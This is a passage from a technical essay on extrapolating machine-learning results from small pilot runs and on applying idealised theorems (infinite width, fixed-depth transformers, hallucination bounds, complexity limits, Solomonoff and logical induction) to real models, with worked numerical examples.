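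Whether to fix the exponents or fit them matters most to a forecast when the pilots cover a narrow range. Fixing both at 1/3 leaves three unknowns that enter the formula linearly, so least squares has a single solution whenever N and D vary separately. But the fixed value may be wrong. In the earlier example, a curve with exponent 1/3 and an unknown floor, drawn through x = 1 and x = 100, gives an excess loss of 0.016 at x = 10,000, where the true value is 0.090. The pilot at x = 10 would reveal the problem, because the curve misses it by 0.06. A developer should check the fixed-exponent fit against every pilot, then make the forecast with both fixed and free exponents. If the two forecasts would lead to different decisions about the large run, an intermediate run is probably worth its cost.

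## Ranking methods and predicting abilities from small runs

A developer choosing between two training methods only needs to know which will reach the lower loss at full size. This is easier than forecasting the loss itself, because errors common to both forecasts cancel. But the method that does better in small runs can do worse at full size, and a lower loss doesn't always mean better scores on the tasks the developer cares about.

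### The crossover scale of two methods

Let C be the training compute, in multiples of the pilot run's compute, and suppose the two methods have excess losses of A₁·C^(−a₁) and A₂·C^(−a₂). Setting them equal gives the crossover scale

C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(a₂ − a₁))

If method 2 starts worse but improves faster, it overtakes method 1 at C*. The table assumes that method 2 starts with 30% more excess loss than method 1 (A₂/A₁ = 1.3).

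| Exponent of method 2 / method 1 | Crossover | Method 2's excess loss at 1,000 times the pilot's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.05 | 190 times the pilot's compute | 8% lower |
| 0.06 / 0.05 | 2.5 × 10^11 times | 21% higher |

In both rows, method 2 is better in the limit. In the second row, if the pilot used 10^20 arithmetic operations, the crossover would come at 2.5 × 10^31 operations, far beyond any training run so far, so method 2's advantage in the limit has no bearing on which method to use.

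The crossover is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents, because the gap is in the denominator of a power. If each method has pilots at C = 1 and C = 100, with a 1% standard error in each excess loss, the standard error of the gap is 2 × 0.01/ln 100 = 0.0043. For a measured gap of 0.05, the 95% range of the crossover is about 90 to 560. For a gap of 0.01, it is about 1.4 million to 10^76, so the pilots show only that the crossover is far beyond their own scale.

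Different loss floors can also produce a crossover. If one method's loss is 1.70 + C^(−0.1) and the other's is 1.69 + 1.02·C^(−0.1), the second is worse in the pilot but better beyond C = 1,024. The floors differ by only 0.01, which is much smaller than the usual error in a fitted floor.

### Crossovers that come from tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how much tuning a small run needs before its loss is worth extrapolating. They fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With four random configurations (choices of learning rate and similar settings) at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

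Small models need more tuning because fewer of their configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random configurations gives a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Poor tuning therefore raises the loss most in the smallest runs, so a method that is hard to tune can seem to catch up with its rival as models grow when only its tuning has improved.

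They tested this approach on the question of whether to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal activations, before or after each sublayer. Putting them before, called pre-norm, is now standard, but the field took nearly three years to settle on it. They fitted both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the fits at 134 million. Pre-norm scaled better over the tested range. Post-norm appeared to overtake it at sizes beyond those tested when they gave each design its own floor, but not when the two shared one.

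A shared floor is the more natural assumption if the floor represents the unpredictability of the text, which doesn't depend on the model. That assumption could be wrong for a design that can't represent some patterns at any size. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune and partly because it performed better near the data, where the fits are most reliable. Their reasoning seems right, though choosing between the two extrapolations would be easier for a researcher who already knew the answer.

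### Reinforcement learning curves that level off

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. Performance is then usually a pass rate, which can't exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with a saturating curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

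Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula separates a method's ceiling from its efficiency, which depends on C_mid and B, so a method can have a higher ceiling than another but be less efficient.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 answers to each. Several rankings of methods reversed as compute grew. Allowing longer answers or using a larger batch size (the number of answers used in each update) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on the pass rate.

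They published fitted values for batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. The smaller batch has a ceiling of 0.610, C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. The larger has a ceiling of 0.645, C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70. The table shows the pass rates these values imply if both runs start at an illustrative 0.30.

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
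| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. The crossover would be at about 30,000 if the starting rate were 0.40, and at about 57,000 if it were zero. Khatri and colleagues first screened design choices with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, a scale at which the larger batch would have looked much worse.

They tested prediction mainly on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch. They fitted the saturating curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the data before 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The saturating curve predicted 0.645 in both cases.

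This is good evidence for the saturating curve over the power law, but it's an easy test of forecasting, because a forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly as accurate. According to the fitted curve, the run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered about 5% of the gain, or at most 0.03 in pass rate, while Khatri and colleagues put the error margin of a fitted ceiling at 0.02.

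Earlier in a run, the ceiling is much harder to estimate. When C is far below C_mid, the curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (R_max − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

The data then determine B and the ratio (R_max − R₀)/C_mid^B, but not R_max and C_mid separately. With B = 1.7, doubling the total gain and making C_mid 1.5 times larger leaves the early curve unchanged. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) therefore gave up on estimating ceilings from runs that hadn't levelled off. They instead fitted a straight line in log C, which describes the curve locally but has no ceiling.

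Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. At a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, the pre-training loss predicted the final puzzle score well. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A split chosen at a small compute budget would therefore have given reinforcement learning too small a share at a larger budget.

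Results on other tasks vary. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions in two computer games for runs with up to 100 times more compute. Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, were much more predictable than average game scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the saturating curve and the straight line as local approximations, and reports that how accurately they predicted results depended on the training data and the type of task.

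Cheng and colleagues also found rankings that reversed with the number of attempts, as Angell and colleagues had for harmful answers. Most often, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, a Qwen model trained on maths improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

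A component's effect on the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the ceiling of an early version of their recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model. A small-scale test of one component should therefore use the other components planned for the large run.

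### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

Researchers often summarise algorithmic progress as a single number, such as "ten times less compute for the same loss". That number is the same at every scale only if the old and new methods have equal exponents. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, used published results to estimate a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and attributed a negligible part of it to changing exponents. But compute budgets also grew over those years, so it is hard to distinguish better algorithms from algorithms that benefit more from scale using such data.

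Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested this by training models themselves. They first removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

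They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each family's excess loss. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The next table compares the LSTM with the 2017-style transformer, using the fitted coefficients. A gain "at 10^22 operations" could refer to the figure in either column.

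| Compute budget (operations) | Compute saved by replacing an LSTM trained at this budget | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained at this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 times less | 14 times more |
| 10^19 | 40 times less | 130 times more |
| 10^22 | 220 times less | 1,300 times more |

Even at one scale, the quoted gain depends on which method's budget is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' headline figure fits the right-hand column. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 from the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for splitting compute, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain on a log scale.

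The total is very uncertain, because the largest experiments used only about 2 × 10^17 operations and the estimate extrapolates to more than 10,000 times as many. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 operations fixed, gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Another weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate carefully but didn't run the broad searches that *Small-Scale Experiments* found necessary. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better.

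They describe the changes to transformers since 2017 as scale-invariant because the fitted scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are nearly equal. But their fits imply that those changes reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^16 operations and 2.0 at 10^22. A gain that looks constant over the tested range can therefore nearly double over a long extrapolation.

Scale-dependent gains also make the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. In the right-hand column, the gain grows roughly as C^0.33, so it rises by almost 60% a year even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, its efficiency gain stays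 at a factor of two.

Whether an innovation's benefit depends on scale matters for forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that an innovation adds the same amount of capability at every compute budget, but notes that the gain could instead grow with the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have limited effect until compute increased. The LSTM results support some dependence on scale, but they come from one historical change and don't establish this extreme case.

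### Why a smooth loss can come with irregular scores

Loss averages over every token in a text, while a benchmark usually counts whole answers as right or wrong. If an answer has 20 tokens that must all be correct, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, its expected score is p^20.

| Probability per token | Loss per token (−ln p) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
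| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

A 50-question test would probably give a score of zero in the first row, and the later rise would look like a sudden new ability. Giving partial credit for correct tokens would show steady progress throughout. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly after a change of metric.

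Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the model has to give the right answer a higher probability than every listed wrong one, while the loss depends only on the probability of the text that actually occurs. If a plausible wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one, the score falls while the loss improves. Early progress is also hard to detect on small tests. With 100 four-choice questions, the standard error near chance level is 4.3 percentage points, so a real rise from 25% to 28% would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

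### How often downstream scores are predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found that scores on 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a simple function of the pre-training loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were noisy, had no trend or improved in a sudden jump. The 39% describes this collection of tasks and models, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a new benchmark will be predictable.

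The ranking of training datasets was fragile too. Comparing models trained on different data requires measuring their losses on a common text. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset scored better at a given loss than models trained on the C4 dataset when the common text was C4. The order reversed when the common text was computer code.

Different experiments also produced different trends for the same task. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Some tasks that seem unpredictable may therefore be predictable with a wider range of models or a better test.

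Other researchers report much better predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training compute and finds that accuracy improves predictably on several popular benchmarks. This is consistent with the 39% figure, since a law can hold on several benchmarks and fail on many others.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the histories of openly available models. Given a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, the network predicts later accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve. The method only works once part of the accuracy curve has been observed. Its low average error could also hide a large error on the few tasks where accuracy jumps suddenly.

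*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses tasks on which small models score near zero. It adds hints so that small models get some questions right, then uses a joint formula for model scale and amount of help to predict accuracy without hints. A curve fitted only to the same models' scores without hints overestimated this accuracy. The method relies on hints and scale affecting accuracy in related ways, which a developer would need to check for each new benchmark.

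Someone who only wants to rank two architectures may be able to compare their losses instead of running benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. Its own pre-norm and post-norm models fell on a common trend for several easy tasks. The architecture that needs less compute to reach a given loss then also needs less compute to reach the matching abilities. However, not every ability necessarily improves as loss falls, and loss can't be used this way to choose training data, because changing the data breaks the correspondence between loss and abilities.

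### Working rules

1. Test each method at three or more well-separated scales, using the largest to check a fit to the others. If each method has its own unknown floor, three scales determine the curve exactly and leave nothing to check it with, so use at least four.
2. Tune both methods thoroughly at every scale, especially the smallest. This is affordable because, when data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters costs about as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.
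3. Work out what it would take to reverse the ranking. If the losing method has r times the winner's excess loss at the largest pilot, and the full run uses s times as much compute, it catches up if its exponent is larger by ln r/ln s. For s = 1,000, that is 0.038 when r = 1.3 but only 0.007 when r = 1.05. The measurement error in the earlier example, ±0.0085, is too large to rule out the second.
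4. A small-scale ranking is fairly safe if the lead is steady or growing across the pilots, the pilots rule out the exponent gap needed to reverse it, and the order is the same with shared and separate floors. For reinforcement learning, the runs should also be long enough to show where each curve levels off.
5. Treat a shrinking lead as a warning of a crossover. Be equally careful when the losing method uses longer answers or larger batches, since these can slow early progress and still raise the ceiling.
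6. Watch for instability as well, because a fitted curve won't predict it. In Khatri and colleagues' smaller-batch runs, training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of answers were being cut off for length.
7. If the ranking is still unclear, run both methods at an intermediate scale where the competing fits predict clearly different results.

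## Applying theorems about unlimited size to real systems

The theorems in this section assume a network of infinite width, inputs of every length or a reasoner with endless time. Anyone who applies them to a real system has to work out what they imply at its actual size. Forecasts from small runs, by contrast, extend measurements to larger scales.

### Networks of infinite width

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. Let n be the number of neurons in a layer (the width) and L the number of layers (the depth). Developers usually draw the initial weights at random with a variance of about 1/n. Each sum then has n random terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as n grows. If L stays fixed, the whole untrained network approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set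 of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) states that in transformers it is the number of attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, that has to grow, and that real networks rarely reach the limit.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler extended the idea to training in 2018. Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the initial weights. Under the usual scaling, each weight moves so little in a very wide network that a first-order expansion becomes exact:

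f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∂f/∂θ

The tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of ∂f/∂θ at x and at x′, and in the limit it stays constant during training. With a squared-error loss and small steps, training then becomes a linear problem with an exact solution, in which the vector of errors on the training examples shrinks as e^(−ηΘt). Here η is the learning rate, t is time and Θ is the matrix of kernel values.

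Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, calculate the corrections for finite width and find that their relative size is about L/n. A network without nonlinear functions shows why. Let q be the average squared activation in one layer. Given that layer, the next layer's activations are n independent Gaussian draws with variance q, so its average squared activation is q times the average of n squared standard normal draws. That factor has mean 1 and variance 2/n, and the factors for different layers are independent. After L layers, the relative variance is

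(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ e^(2L/n) − 1

Each layer of width n adds an error of order 1/n, and these errors compound with depth. At width 1,000, the variance is 2% with ten layers and 640% with a thousand. The variance goes to zero as n grows with the depth L fixed, but not if L grows in proportion to n.

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, so its ratio of depth to width, L/n, is 1/128, or about 0.008. The ratio is also about 0.008 for two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (32 layers of width 4,096) and one with 405 billion (126 layers of width 16,384). The larger version has about 50 times as many parameters but is no closer to the infinite-width limit by this measure. Liu and Gore argue that the best ratio of width to depth is constant, which implies that larger future models will be no closer either.

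The relevant width may also not be 12,288. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, so the ratio is 1 if width is measured by the number of heads. Roberts and Yaida derive L/n for plain layered networks, but all these models have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Roberts and Yaida show that these connections make larger ratios workable, so 0.008 is only a rough guide for a transformer.

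### The limit that keeps feature learning

The tangent kernel would describe a trained language model poorly even if L/n were tiny. In the kernel limit, training doesn't change how the hidden layers respond to an input, so the network learns no new features. Ringel and colleagues point out that a transformer would then be equivalent to a linear model, and extensive research on linear models never produced anything close to a transformer's performance.

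Feature learning disappears because of a choice about scaling. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ a_j·σ(w_j·x)

where σ is the nonlinear function and the sum runs over n neurons. A step of gradient descent moves each w_j by an amount of order 1/√n. This changes each neuron's contribution to the output by order 1/n, and the n contributions add up to a change of order 1. The output learns while each neuron hardly changes. If the factor in front is 1/n and the learning rate is n times larger, each w_j moves by order 1 and the output still changes by order 1. Features then survive in the limit. "Infinite width" is therefore ambiguous until one specifies how the initial weights and learning rates scale with n.

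Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the feature-learning limit for deep networks in 2021, and it has proved useful for choosing learning rates. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. In a hidden layer the effects of these changes tend to add together, so the output of a neuron with n inputs shifts by about n times the learning rate. Keeping the shift the same at every width requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model of width 256 with 40 million parameters, then transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with width 4,096 and 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model did better than the published model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

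This works at a width of 256 because only the best learning rate has to be near its limit. The loss can still be far from its limit and keep falling as the model widens. The theory doesn't fully explain the success, since Ringel and colleagues note that such recipes come from an analysis of the very start of training and only "appear to apply" to the rest. The recipes also cover only width, so a developer who changes the depth, batch size or length of training needs other rules or more tuning.

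The simpler limit is still good for choosing the initial weights. In the linear network above, a variance of 1.1/n instead of 1/n multiplies the average squared activation by about 9,400 over 96 layers, while 0.9/n shrinks it to 0.00004 of its starting value. The infinite-width calculation gives the safe value, and the finite-width fluctuations around it are small. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes infinite width as a toy model of limited use, and uses the corrections in L/n to explain how networks learn features.

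### Transformers of fixed depth

Complexity theorists let the length of the input grow. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews proofs that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only what a family of threshold circuits can. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and the depth stays bounded. Most theorists believe that these circuits can't determine whether two points in a network of links are connected. If they are right, no such transformer can do it in a single pass for inputs of every length.

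A transformer can test whether a chain of links connects two points by doubling the distance it covers with each group of layers. If one group has found all pairs of points within k links of each other, the next can find all pairs within 2k links by checking for a point within k links of both. Twenty groups can therefore cover about a million links. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough, so a transformer of depth d can solve the problem for lengths up to 2^O(d).

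The length of path a model can follow depends heavily on the constant hidden in that O. If each doubling took 4 layers, a 96-layer model could do 24 doublings and follow paths of about 17 million links. If each took 12 layers, the same model could follow paths of only 256 links. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Letting the model write out intermediate steps loosens the bound, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* finds that adding depth is more efficient in theory, because the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length. But nobody can add layers to a finished model for one difficult question, while the model can write extra tokens at any time.

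The amount of sequential computation before an answer is a scarce resource here, as the theorem implies, but the theorem is a poor explanation for failures on short inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted correctly. The theorem doesn't explain V3's errors well, even though the model that reasons step by step succeeded, because threshold gates are good at counting and the word has only eight letters. Kalai and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty is that models receive words in multi-letter tokens.

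### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a computable function from text to text, and the truth as a function f that gives one correct answer to every input. They list the models in a given class, in every state of training, as h_0, h_1, h_2, ..., and all possible inputs as s_0, s_1, s_2, .... They choose f(s_i) to differ from the answers that h_0 to h_i give to s_i. Model h_k is therefore wrong about s_k and every later input, so each model on the list makes infinitely many errors. The class can include every model that runs in polynomial time, and therefore every existing model.

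Suppose the programs are listed from shortest to longest, and the inputs are too. A program of B bits comes at around position 2^B, and the input at that position is also about B bits long. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. The construction therefore guarantees errors only on prompts of around 16 gigabytes or more, unless a much shorter program computes the same function. A million-token prompt is about 4 megabytes. A different f could contradict the model on short prompts, or on all prompts, but it would have no connection with the questions people ask.

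Xu and colleagues conclude that models without external aids can't be used automatically in any safety-critical decision, but this doesn't follow from their proof. The proof also applies to the software in a pacemaker, which can't compute every function, yet engineers approve such software for one task at a time. The theorem does rule out a general problem solver that answers everything and never errs, so a vendor who promised one would be wrong. Xu and colleagues also make exceptions for models that refuse to answer and for outside tools that supply more information about the function the model is meant to compute.

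Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. For example, if each whole number i, starting from 0, has probability 2^(−i−1), the infinitely many numbers from 30 upwards have a total probability of less than one in a billion. They prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes.

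However, their proof uses a program that memorises every short input, and the data it needs grows exponentially with input length. With an alphabet of 27 characters, and 1% of inputs longer than 20 characters, their formula requires about 8 × 10^33 examples to reduce the probability to just over 2%. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the figure can be huge, and say their aim was to rebut the first theorem. They do rebut it, but a result about unlimited data is no more informative about a real model than a result about an unlimited number of inputs.

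Kalai and colleagues give an account with explicit error terms. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and define the singleton rate s as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a model trained on those examples is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

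Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. They also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate below a similar upper bound. The table gives both bounds for s = 20% and δ = 0.

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | no bound | 33% |
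| 10^6 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10^8 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10^10 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The summary of the result, that such a model errs on at least a fifth of birthdays if a fifth of birthday facts appear once, is close to accurate at a hundred million examples. Below about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is vacuous. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala instead becomes vacuous when the corpus grows too large relative to the number of statements missing from it, unless one adds a further assumption.

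The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable for finished products. A model that answers "I don't know" to every doubtful birthday makes no errors, but its δ is large, so the bound no longer restricts it. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. They attribute the errors that remain in finished models largely to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess can't score worse than "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and announcing t in advance. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

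### Whether computational hardness caps intelligence

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that machines can't become much more capable than people. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument from posts by the technologist Ramez Naam and remarks by Nathan Myhrvold. In this argument, the tasks that matter belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems, for which every known exact method takes a time that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. The best machine could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, which would bring slightly larger rewards with small long-term consequences.

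Naam gives a numerical version. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its makers can design a mind only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as them, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the machine could copy itself, and the copy would be as intelligent as the original. Naam's model also holds computing resources fixed, although a capable machine could acquire more.

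Branwen's main objection is that the theorems are usually about solving the worst cases exactly. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but people have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly and found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The hardness result for Go is about how difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it implies nothing about the 19 by 19 board people play on. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that a particular instance of a hard problem need not be hard.

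He also objects that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Better code and hardware can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, which he thinks could let a machine handle problems several times larger. Whether he is right depends on how fast the work grows with the problem size, n. If the work grows as n², a million times more computing allows problems 1,000 times larger. If it grows as 2^n, the extra computing adds only 20 to n, which is a 40% increase at n = 50. If it grows as 1.1^n, the extra computing adds 145. The last two rates are both exponential, so knowing that a problem takes exponential time isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

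Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with a leading program's 2016 rating of 3358. The gap implies that the program would score about 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

There is still a case for taking hardness seriously. In *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter calls complexity a decent heuristic, especially when one uses the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Encryption supports this. Trying all the keys of a 128-bit cipher at a billion billion per second would take about 10 trillion years, and a more intelligent attacker would do no better without finding a weakness in the cipher. But cryptographers rely on the estimated search time for a specific key length, not on the growth rate alone, and Branwen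 notes that spies usually get around encryption by stealing keys or tampering with computers.

An argument for a cap on machine intelligence would need similar numbers for the tasks in question, including how good an approximation must be and what a better one is worth. Naam and Myhrvold don't give these numbers. Branwen's essay refutes their argument but doesn't establish how far machine intelligence can go, which he agrees would take a much more detailed analysis.

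### Reasoners with unlimited time

Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), and predicts the next bit from the weighted mixture. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The mixture then gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times its true probability, so its total divergence from the truth, however long the sequence, is at most K·ln 2 nats. For a single bit, the divergence is at least twice the squared error in the predicted probability, so the expected sum of squared errors over all time is at most

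K·ln 2 / 2

If K is 1,000, the sum is at most 347, and on average no more than about 35,000 predictions are off by more than 0.1. This bound holds for sequences of every length, so it has the form we would want from a finite guarantee. But no algorithm can compute K in general or carry out the ideal method exactly. A known program for the source gives an upper limit on K, but someone who has that program has little need for the method. The bound also limits the total error but not when errors occur, so the worst predictions could come late and at the moments that matter most.

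The same proof gives a practical bound for a finite list of models. If N forecasting models start with equal weights and the weights are updated by Bayes' rule, the mixture's total log loss (the sum of −ln of the probabilities it gave to what happened) exceeds the best model's by at most ln N, after any number of predictions. For a million models, the bound is 13.8 nats, or 0.014 per prediction after 1,000 predictions. Every quantity in the bound is known, but it is useful only if at least one of the models is good.

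Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders bet, and requires that no trader that computes its bets in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this requirement and derive many other properties from the requirement. For example, if a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the probability given to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer than n days to find.

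There is no useful deadline for these probabilities to get close to their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their requirement still holds if one replaces the probabilities on any finite number of days with nonsense. Geyer's rule that returns 42 for every sample below ten billion is a similar case. A better analysis couldn't supply a general deadline either. In the limit, provable statements get probability 1 and disprovable ones get 0. If a program could calculate a day by which each probability was within ¼ of its limit, it could wait until that day and separate provable statements from disprovable ones by checking which probabilities exceeded ½. A strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any such program for a consistent system containing basic arithmetic.

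The theorem still shows that a single computable procedure can have all these desirable properties together, which wasn't obvious. Someone designing a practical reasoner therefore needn't assume that the properties conflict in principle. To find out how well the reasoner estimates after an hour of computing, the designer has to test it on statements whose answers are already known.
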